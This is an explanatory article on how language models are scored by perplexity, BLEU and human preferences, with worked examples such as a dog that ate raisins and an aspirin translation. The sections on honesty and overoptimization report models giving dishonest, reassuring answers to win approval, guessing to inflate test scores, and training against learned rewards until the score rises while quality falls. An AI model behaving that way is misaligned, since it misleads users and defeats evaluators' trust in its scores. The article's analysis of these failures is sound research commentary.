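# BLEU, Perplexity and Human Preference Scores as Measures of Language Model Quality

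## What a quality score for a language model has to measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many translation systems. Researchers have judged these models mainly by three kinds of score. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human-written text. Human preference scores summarise people's choices between answers. All three are called measures of "quality", but they rest on different evidence and can give conflicting results for the same answer.

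### How a model comes to answer questions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. After "The vet examined the", the token "dog" might get 0.3, "cat" 0.2 and "carburettor" almost nothing. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage.

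In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the text in a very large collection as probable as they can. The model learns to match the way people write. A high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ put it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), because no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a misconception that thousands of people have written down can have a high probability.

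A language model would make errors even if its training text contained none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on these errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a pretrained model should state false dates for at least about a fifth of the birthdays. The model can learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. The bound would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but such a model would fit the training text very badly.

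A pretrained model only continues text, so a question may get more questions in return. Post-training turns it into something that answers. Developers give it examples of good answers, and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): a second model learns to predict which answers people will choose, and its score serves as a reward. In the idealised case that Aboulalaâ describes, the probability of an answer changes like this:

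$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, an answer whose reward is one point higher than a rival's becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training. Accuracy affects the result only to the extent that r depends on it.

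### Three sources of evidence

The probability that a model gives to real text is the easiest evidence to collect, since it comes directly from the quantity that pretraining optimises. Raschka, in *Evaluating Generative Large Language Models*, calls perplexity an "intrinsic" metric for this reason, and BLEU "extrinsic" because it applies to what the model writes. Raschka regards both as surrogates for human judgment, which is slow, expensive and subjective.

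Scoring an output by its similarity to a reference, meaning a human-written text, rests on the assumption, stated by Oliva, Correia and colleagues in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025), that the closer the output is to the reference, the better it is. But most tasks have many good outputs. Iyyer's lecture slides *Evaluating text generation* (2023) list "no single right answer" as the basic problem in judging a translation.

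People can compare two answers without a reference text, but each rater has to decide what "better" means, and two raters may define it differently.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a dog owner tells a chatbot that their dog ate a box of raisins an hour ago but seems fine, and asks whether they can wait until morning to get help. The right answer is no, because raisins poison some dogs, and a dog that seems well can have kidney failure a day or more later.

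| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Fluent and true | No. Raisins can cause kidney failure in a dog that seems fine, so call a vet tonight. |
| Fluent and false | Yes. Raisins cannot cause kidney failure in a dog that seems fine, so call a vet tomorrow. |
| Clumsy and true | Not wait. Raisin can break kidney of dog, also dog what look okay. Vet, phone now. |
| Warm and false | What a frightening evening, and how lucky your dog is to have you. Please don't worry: raisins never hurt a dog that seems fine. Get some sleep, both of you. |

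The two fluent answers differ in three of their seventeen words. The clumsy answer shares only four words with the true fluent one ("can", "kidney", "dog" and "vet"), but an owner who followed it would do the right thing.

Iyyer's definition of fluency covers grammar and idiomatic word choice. Translation researchers pair fluency with adequacy, which is whether the output conveys the meaning of the original with nothing lost, added or distorted. Adequacy differs from accuracy, which is whether a statement is true, so a faithful translation of a false sentence is adequate but inaccurate.

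Structure is the order and connection of the parts, and a text with bad grammar can still have good structure. The clumsy answer is quite well structured because it opens with the verdict, gives the reason and closes with what to do.

The warm answer involves emotional intelligence, which Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) define in *AttuneBench* as the ability to perceive, understand and respond appropriately to other people's emotional states. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar model from psychology, which has four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them in thought, understanding them and managing them. They criticize existing tests for often counting politeness as emotional intelligence.

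Lubrano and colleagues used the participants' own preferences to decide what counts as responding "appropriately". That is reasonable for most conversations, but it would be a poor standard in the raisin case. The warm answer acknowledges and soothes the owner's fear, and the owner may well like it best at eleven at night, but it leaves the dog untreated. Emotional intelligence in the sense that matters here requires helping the person, which a pleasing response may not do.

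A response can be warm without being false. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, discusses a user whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether something could have been done differently. The model should not simply say that nothing could have been done. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. It is less clear whether training can reliably produce such answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth reduced reliability, even though its instructions for making responses warmer required every factual detail to stay the same.

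### True but dishonest, honest but false

Accuracy is a relation between a statement and the world, while honesty also involves the speaker. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states.

Even that definition of honesty fails to rule out some deceptions. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses an old example from linguistics. John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and Mary believes it, but she also had a date with him the night before, so her answer is plainly dishonest. Anthropic's constitution covers such cases by including "technically true statements" among the ways of creating a false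 impression.

Conversely, the same answer can be honest or dishonest. In the dog example, a model that had learned from its training text that raisins are harmless would be making an honest mistake when it gave its fluent false answer. Another model might answer that raisins are dangerous when asked neutrally, but dishonestly give this owner the same seventeen-word answer because reassurance tends to earn approval. No score based on the answer alone can distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator also needs some evidence of what the model treats as true.

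*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty by comparing what a model said about a fact when given a reason to lie with what it appeared to believe. To identify the belief, it then asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as the belief. None of the leading models it reported was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), while honesty fell (−0.60). These models date from early 2025, and the levels may have changed since, but the opposite correlations are a strong reason not to read an accuracy score as an honesty score.

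The method catches only outright falsehoods, so Mary would pass. It also depends on treating consistent answers as beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because an outsider can check it without determining what a machine believes.

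Honesty includes conveying real uncertainty, which can be judged by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Aboulalaâ explains that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration about tokens. But a probability of 0.7 for the next token estimates how often that token follows such a text, and does not directly measure whether the finished sentence is true. Common ways of marking tests also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits its doubt.

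### Validity and correlation

A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists, who study traits such as personality that can't be measured directly, call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity.

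Correlations between tests are one kind of evidence about what a score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. Their scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all the scores correlate equally, the tests may be measuring some general ability, and there is little evidence that the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular. Likewise, "fluency" and "accuracy" scores that always rise and fall together may reflect a general ability rather than two separate qualities.

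Researchers usually check a metric for generated text by having people rate a set of outputs, scoring the same outputs with the metric, and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. They can compare each model's average score, at system level, or the scores for individual passages, at segment level. Strong correlation is generally harder to achieve at segment level, because errors on single passages partly cancel out in an average.

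A metric's good correlation with human judgment on one task is weak evidence that it will correlate well on another. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that the usual form of BLEU correlated very weakly, if at all, with people's judgments of conversational replies. Oliva and colleagues collected conflicting findings about ROUGE, a relative of BLEU for summaries. Its single-word version was the weakest variant in one study and the best in another that used different data.

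The result also depends on which quality the raters were judging. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) examined how metrics are evaluated at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and found that the evaluation favors adequacy over fluency. A metric that also favored adequacy beat a more balanced one under the standard evaluation, but lost to it after the researchers corrected the imbalance. A claim that a score correlates with human judgment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what people were judging. If raters liked the warm false answer about raisins best, a score that agreed with them perfectly would be useless for measuring accuracy, even though it would be an excellent measure of what they liked.

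### When the score becomes the target

Even a score that correlates strongly with quality across existing models may become unreliable once developers train models to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Among models that nobody built to raise the score, the ones with warmer answers may also be the more careful ones, which would make warmth a fair sign of quality. Once developers train for the score, they are searching for whatever raises it, including any answers that it rates too highly.

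Translation provides a clear example that involves no further training. A system can produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a learned metric (a model trained to predict human ratings) scores highest against the other candidates. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared the results with human ratings. The metric used for selection overestimated the quality of the chosen translations, and so did other learned metrics that played no part in the selection. Selecting with several metrics at once reduced the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that select outputs in this way, and left the official ranking to human evaluators.

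A quality score can exaggerate an improvement, and it can also rise while quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word "overoptimization" only for the second case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discussed the overoptimization of learned rewards in connection with Goodhart's law. The reward in RLHF can fail in the same way because it is a prediction of people's choices and developers train models directly to maximize it.

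### Four positions

Researchers and developers disagree about which scores to trust. Defenders of perplexity argue that it is the best general measure of a model because predicting human text well draws on so much knowledge of language and the world. Defenders of BLEU and similar scores argue that measuring how close a model's output is to a competent person's text is inexpensive, repeatable and good enough for comparing systems. Advocates of preference scores argue that answers are meant for the people who read them, so those people's choices should determine which model is better. Others argue that no single number can measure fluency, structure, accuracy, honesty and emotional intelligence together, and that each needs its own test.

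## The case for perplexity

To calculate a model's perplexity, a researcher takes a text that a person wrote, ideally one that was not in the training data, and records the probability that the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. The model does not write anything. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprise, which is near 0 for a token that the model expected and large for an unlikely one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

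$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right) = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.16. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. The last token accounts for half the total surprise. If its probability had been 0.001, the perplexity would have been 10, and a single probability of zero makes it infinite. The best possible perplexity is 1, which requires the model to give every token in the sentence a probability of 1.

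Researchers often report the average surprise itself, which they call log loss, cross-entropy loss or simply "loss". Potts notes in *Methods and metrics*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that perplexity is the exponential of this loss. The model with the lower loss on a text therefore also has the lower perplexity.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. Recognizing a word is harder when many words could plausibly follow the previous one. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to this difficulty, because recognition is easy even with a thousand-word vocabulary if only ten words can follow any given word. Perplexity gives the effective number of choices. Researchers now usually compare models by their perplexity on the same text.

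### Why true probabilities give the lowest loss

Perplexity is appealing partly because it is easy to measure. It can be computed on any suitable text without raters or reference answers, and the same model and text give the same result each time. Each token is a small test of the model's predictions, so a million tokens provide a million tests with little effort.

Defenders of perplexity also value it as a broad test of knowledge. Knowing the capital of Australia helps a model predict the next word after "The capital of Australia is", and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. A model that lacks such knowledge will usually predict some words in a large and varied text less well, which raises its perplexity, although a model with low perplexity can still produce wrong output.

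A more technical argument is that log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose that "dog" comes next in 70% of passages like the one at hand. If the model gives "dog" a probability of p and the alternatives, treated here as a single outcome, the rest, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

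The slope of this function is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. Overconfidence at p = 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76, and underconfidence at p = 0.5 raises it to 0.69. If the model's score were instead the probability it gave to the correct word, its average score would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which keeps rising until p = 1, so the best strategy would be to give "dog" a probability of 1 every time.

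The same result holds for any number of possible tokens. Average log loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

Log loss therefore favours calibration, unlike the right-or-wrong marking that Kalai and colleagues criticised for rewarding guesses. But calibration isn't enough for a low loss. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will have a lower loss. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts what people write next, whether or not what they write is true.

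### Scaling laws

Perplexity has had its greatest practical influence through scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount that Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most common formula in 2022:

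$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the constants to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. By their formula, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of fresh text should reach a loss of about 2.48, or a perplexity of 12. Their estimate of E is 1.35, so no model of this kind could get below a perplexity of about 3.9 on their text. The 95% confidence interval for that minimum is wide, from 2.7 to 5.0.

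A developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve and use it to plan a training run that is too expensive to repeat. Marin, a group that publishes its models and training recipes, made such a forecast for its Delphi series. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one model in the series, the group registered a prediction of the largest model's final loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and was based on models that used 300 times less computing power than the largest model's run.

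Scaling laws have also misled developers. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of text, and early large models were trained too little as a result. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Small experiments are easy to get wrong. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only four combinations of training settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

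### The Meena study

Lower perplexity matters to users mainly if it makes a model better to talk to. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested this connection in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, using Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They trained many versions on the same collection of social media conversations, varying features such as the number of layers and the length of training. Then they compared each version's perplexity with people's ratings of its replies.

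Crowdworkers first judged whether a reply made sense in context. They were told to say no if anything seemed off, including a factual error. If the reply made sense, they judged whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The second question was meant to catch chatbots that gave vague replies. A version's overall score was the average of the two percentages. A trivial program that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" was sensible 70% of the time but never specific, so it scored 35%.

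The researchers collected these judgments in two ways. Every version replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, and five workers labelled each reply. People also chatted freely with each version, for 100 conversations of at least 14 turns. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Perplexity had an R² of 0.93 with sensibleness and 0.94 with specificity on the fixed conversations, and 0.93 with the overall score in free chat. These values are high for an automatic score, and BLEU has a poor record on conversational replies.

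The conditions were very favourable to perplexity, though, because all the versions had the same training data, tokens and method of choosing replies, and the correlation was only at system level. The fixed conversations were mostly small talk and left out harder factual questions and basic arithmetic. The ratings also did not cover empathy, and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that volunteers said showed empathy and personality, scored only 31%.

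The same study contains some evidence against relying on perplexity alone. The best version of Meena scored 72% in free chat, against 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues raised Meena's score to 79% by changing how the chatbot chose its words and adding a rule that discarded repetitive replies. They did this without retraining the model, so its perplexity on human text stayed the same.

### How well loss predicts performance on tasks

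Newer studies have tested whether pretraining loss predicts performance on "downstream" tasks, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. The best evidence that it does comes from models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various stages of training. Models that had trained on the same data and reached a similar loss performed similarly on the test tasks, even when their internal designs were very different. Changing the training data, however, substantially altered the relationship between loss and performance. The study measured performance by the probability that a model gave to the correct answers, which is closer to perplexity than the share of questions answered correctly is.

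Qin and colleagues trained some models on fresh text, some on repeated text and some on paraphrases. When they plotted average accuracy on five tests against loss, the results from all three groups fell on a single curve. For models of this size and this collection of text, loss was enough to predict average accuracy, however the model had reached that loss.

Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On others, performance jumped suddenly, followed no visible trend, or got worse as the loss fell.

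A sudden jump in ability is compatible with the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because two models with equal loss may be equally good at a task even if nobody could have predicted that ability from weaker models. Tasks on which models get worse as their perplexity improves are a more serious problem for perplexity as a measure of quality.

The choice of test text matters too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama did better. When they measured the loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. A single perplexity figure may therefore be measured on the wrong kind of text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, a paper from 2026, reports accurate predictions for 14 benchmarks from losses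 alone, but an accurate fit required more than 200 separate test sets.

Defenders can reply that accuracy has its own problems. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, particularly for small models, and that loss-based scores generally gave smoother trends. Accuracy can also miss progress in small models, which may steadily give more probability to the right answers while still getting almost every question wrong.

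In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the largest Delphi model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the results of much smaller models. The large model scored 25.9%, and a standard forecast based on the small models' accuracy missed by 13 percentage points. When the researchers had a stronger model give the small ones varying amounts of help, so that they no longer scored near zero, the forecast came within 3 points. They wanted to predict accuracy directly because they regard pretraining loss as an "imperfect proxy" for the abilities that developers care about.

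The connection weakens further once developers fine-tune a pretrained model, adapting it to a particular use. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in three of the groups, some models with lower loss did worse than models with higher loss. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that long pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models with identical pretraining loss performed substantially differently on tasks. These results support using loss to compare pretrained models that share their training data, but give much less reason to choose between two finished chatbots by their perplexity.

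### Limits that its users accept

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total probability of 0.01. If the first divides the sentence into four tokens, its perplexity is 3.16, as in the example above. If the second divides it into two, its perplexity is 10. The second model looks far worse, although it predicted the sentence equally well.

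The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by a quantity that is the same for both models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends bits per byte, which measures surprise in bits, using base-2 logarithms, and divides it by the number of bytes in the text. A probability of 0.01 is a surprise of 6.64 bits, so if the sentence is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.33. This corrects for differences in how models split text into tokens, but the score still depends on the text. A model can have a higher perplexity on poetry than on legal contracts because poetry is harder to predict, and Potts warns against comparing perplexities across datasets.

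Post-training causes a deeper difficulty. Pretraining teaches a model to match human text, and perplexity measures how well it does that, but RLHF trains the model for a different objective. A chatbot that has learned to answer questions will give a lower probability than before to a forum thread in which one question leads to three more, so its perplexity on forum text can rise as it becomes more useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* accordingly treats perplexity as the standard measure for pretraining, with other measures for later stages.

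### Scoring text that a model wrote

Researchers also have one model write something and then calculate the perplexity of that output under another model. This use of perplexity is easy to confuse with the first. In the Meena study, a low perplexity meant that the chatbot was good at predicting what people wrote, whereas here it means that the other model can easily predict the output, which may still be very bad writing.

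*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) describes how a model that searches for highly probable continuations writes bland, often repetitive text. Good human writing contains a fair number of words that are hard to predict. The paper proposes drawing each word at random from a limited set of likely candidates, which keeps some of that variety while excluding the very improbable words that can make a passage incoherent.

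Meena also gave worse replies when it searched for the most probable ones. Asked why it liked the ocean, it could give varied replies about snorkelling or the smell of the sea when it drew words at random. A search for the most probable replies put "Why don't you like the ocean?" first, and most of the others were versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." A moderate preference for probable replies did help. Generating 20 at random and keeping the most probable raised the score by about ten points over generating just one, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

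*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity as a measure of fluency. The researchers used several methods to push models towards a topic, such as carrots, and collected 1,000 short outputs for each combination of model, method and topic. One outside model calculated the perplexity of the outputs and another rated their fluency from 0 to 2. The fluency ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 1,200. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero.

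Five of their examples help to explain why:

| Output | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A statement of London's population | 14.41 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Once a phrase has appeared two or three times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each further word adds very little surprise. The question about the carrot is grammatical, but it is odd and short, which gives the scoring model little context for predicting the word "carrot". The share of distinct words in an output, a much cruder measure, correlated at 0.81 with fluency.

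That comparison is a little unfair to perplexity. The instructions for rating fluency listed repetition as a reason for the lowest score, which favors any measure that counts repeated words. Some of the methods also made models repeat themselves far more than an ordinary chatbot would, so the correlation might well be better on ordinary output. Macocco and colleagues criticize the use of perplexity for judging individual generated texts, but allow that it may be suitable for comparing models.

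## The case for BLEU and other comparisons with a human text

Repeating "carrots are carrot" endlessly may get a good perplexity, but it would get a very low BLEU score because hardly any of it would match a reference. Papineni and colleagues at IBM designed BLEU as a stand-in for human judges of machine translation, so that developers could score a system after every small change.

### How BLEU works

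BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, such as the 3-gram "take aspirin before". For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates precision, which is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

A plain count of matching n-grams can give a bad output a perfect score. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output that consists of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7, because "the" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that each n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

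BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. A system could still get high precisions by writing very little and including only the words it was sure of, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty (BP) for outputs that are shorter than the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

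An output identical to the reference scores 1. The original method allowed several references for each sentence, so that an output could match any of a number of good wordings, but researchers often use only one reference.

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take aspirin before the operation", and a system produces "the patient should take aspirin before the operation". Ignoring case and punctuation, the counts are:

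| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

When the output leaves out "not", the only sequences that fail to match the reference are those that run across the gap, such as "should take". The geometric mean of the n-gram precisions is 0.69. The output has eight words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. The BLEU score is therefore about 0.61, which is high for a translation that could harm the patient.

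Another system might write "before surgery the patient must avoid aspirin", which is correct. Four of its seven words occur in the reference, but the only longer sequence that does is "the patient". Because BLEU multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the score 0. Many programs use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. With the default smoothing in SacreBLEU, a widely used program for calculating BLEU, the correct translation scores about 0.12, a fifth of the dangerous translation's score.

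Defenders of BLEU reply that nobody should use it on one sentence. Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole test sets, and it adds up the matches across all the sentences before calculating the precisions. In a test set of just these two translations, the precisions would be 12/15, 7/13, 4/11 and 2/9, and the score would be about 0.35. In a test set of two thousand sentences, every system will sometimes produce words that aren't in the reference and sometimes match it by luck. If this happens to all the systems about equally often, it will lower their scores without changing their ranking.

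That condition matters because a system that habitually words things differently from the reference loses credit throughout the test set, and making the set longer doesn't help.

### Why developers adopted it

BLEU needs no raters once the references exist, and an ordinary computer can score thousands of sentences in seconds. It also requires no training data, so it works in any language for which someone can supply references.

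Like perplexity, BLEU is repeatable, whereas human scores are much less consistent. For *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. An automatic evaluator that Tencent had built from two large language models was more consistent, but its scores for the same translation still varied by 3.3 points over ten runs.

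BLEU scores depend on the settings used. BLEU needs a rule for dividing text into words, even for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between them. Scores calculated under different rules are not comparable, and SacreBLEU exists largely so that researchers use the same ones.

There was also good early evidence that BLEU scores agreed with human judgments. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reports that when Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese-to-English translations, its ranking of five systems correlated with human judgments, and its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. Later studies found similar agreement in many cases. By 2006, developers were using BLEU to set their systems' internal weights, and conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU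 score, without showing any translations.

### Same score, different quality

Callison-Burch and colleagues thought that this reliance had gone too far, partly because BLEU checks word order only within n-grams. They took a machine translation that began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and cut it wherever two neighbouring words did not occur together in a reference. The resulting pieces can be put in any order without losing a match. If the output has k words and b matching two-word sequences, at least (k − b)! orders have a similar score. Here k is 18, counting punctuation marks, and b is 10, which gives 8!, or 40,320. One of these versions begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm".

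BLEU scores also don't depend on which unmatched words an output contains. "When" and "taken" did not occur in any of the four references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not have changed the score. BLEU also gives important words no more weight than words like "the".

No serious system shuffles the words in its sentences at random, so this argument shows what BLEU allows rather than what usually happens. The number of possible orders also falls as translations improve. When every two-word sequence matches, k − b is 1 and only one order remains.

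In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran its annual comparison of translation systems. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy. Of the seven entries for Arabic to English, the one the judges rated best came sixth by BLEU.

A good translation and a garbled one can have similar numbers of matches with the reference texts. In one example, a reference said that an Iranian official "would boycott the conference". The judges' favourite said he "will not attend", which means much the same but doesn't count as a match. The entry that came second by BLEU was garbled and never said he was staying away. It matched 27 single words and 10 four-word sequences, while the good translation matched 24 and 12. The judges gave the good translation 5 and 4 for adequacy and the garbled one 3 and 2.

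Across all seven entries, BLEU had an R² of only 0.14 with adequacy and 0.002 with fluency. Without the entry the judges rated highest, the figures were 0.87 and 0.74. For that entry, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six were fully automatic systems of one type, trained on the same texts and mostly tuned to raise BLEU.

A defender of BLEU could fairly object that an entry with human help is not a test of machine translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Systran, an automatic system based on rules rather than statistics. They compared its French-to-English translations with those of two statistical systems, one trained on the full set of training texts and the other on only a sixty-fourth of them. They chose that fraction so that the second system's BLEU score would be just above Systran's.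 Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and judged Systran's quality to be far higher than its BLEU score implied.

"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) considers BLEU suitable for following changes in a single system and for comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways or for detecting improvements that affect only a few sentences. By this standard, a difference in BLEU between a general chatbot and a specialised translation program is weak evidence about which translates better.

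### How one bad system can flatter a metric

An unusual system can also make a metric look much better than it is. Suppose four good systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33 (out of 100), and people rate them 71, 73, 70 and 72. The correlation is zero, so BLEU doesn't help in choosing between them. Now add a terrible system with a BLEU score of 10 and a rating of 30. The correlation for the five systems is 0.99, although BLEU still doesn't help in choosing among the four good ones.

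*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur et al., 2020) showed that outlier systems had made researchers falsely confident in metrics. A high correlation with human scores in an old competition may therefore mean only that the metric could identify the worst entry. Partly for this reason, the WMT competition now mainly checks whether a metric ranks systems as people do.

BLEU has a more basic problem outside translation, where two good answers may share no words. The original text largely fixes what a translation has to say, but a good reply to "How was your weekend?" might be "We went hiking" or "Don't ask". This helps to explain why Liu and colleagues, in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, found weak correlations between BLEU and human judgment on Twitter conversations and none on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

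### ROUGE, chrF and COMET

Several later metrics keep the comparison with a reference but change how it works. ROUGE, which researchers use mostly for summaries, emphasises recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. Recall suits summaries, which often leave out important points. In the aspirin example, though, it still favours the dangerous translation, which contains eight of the reference's nine words (a single-word recall of 0.89), over the correct one, which contains four (0.44).

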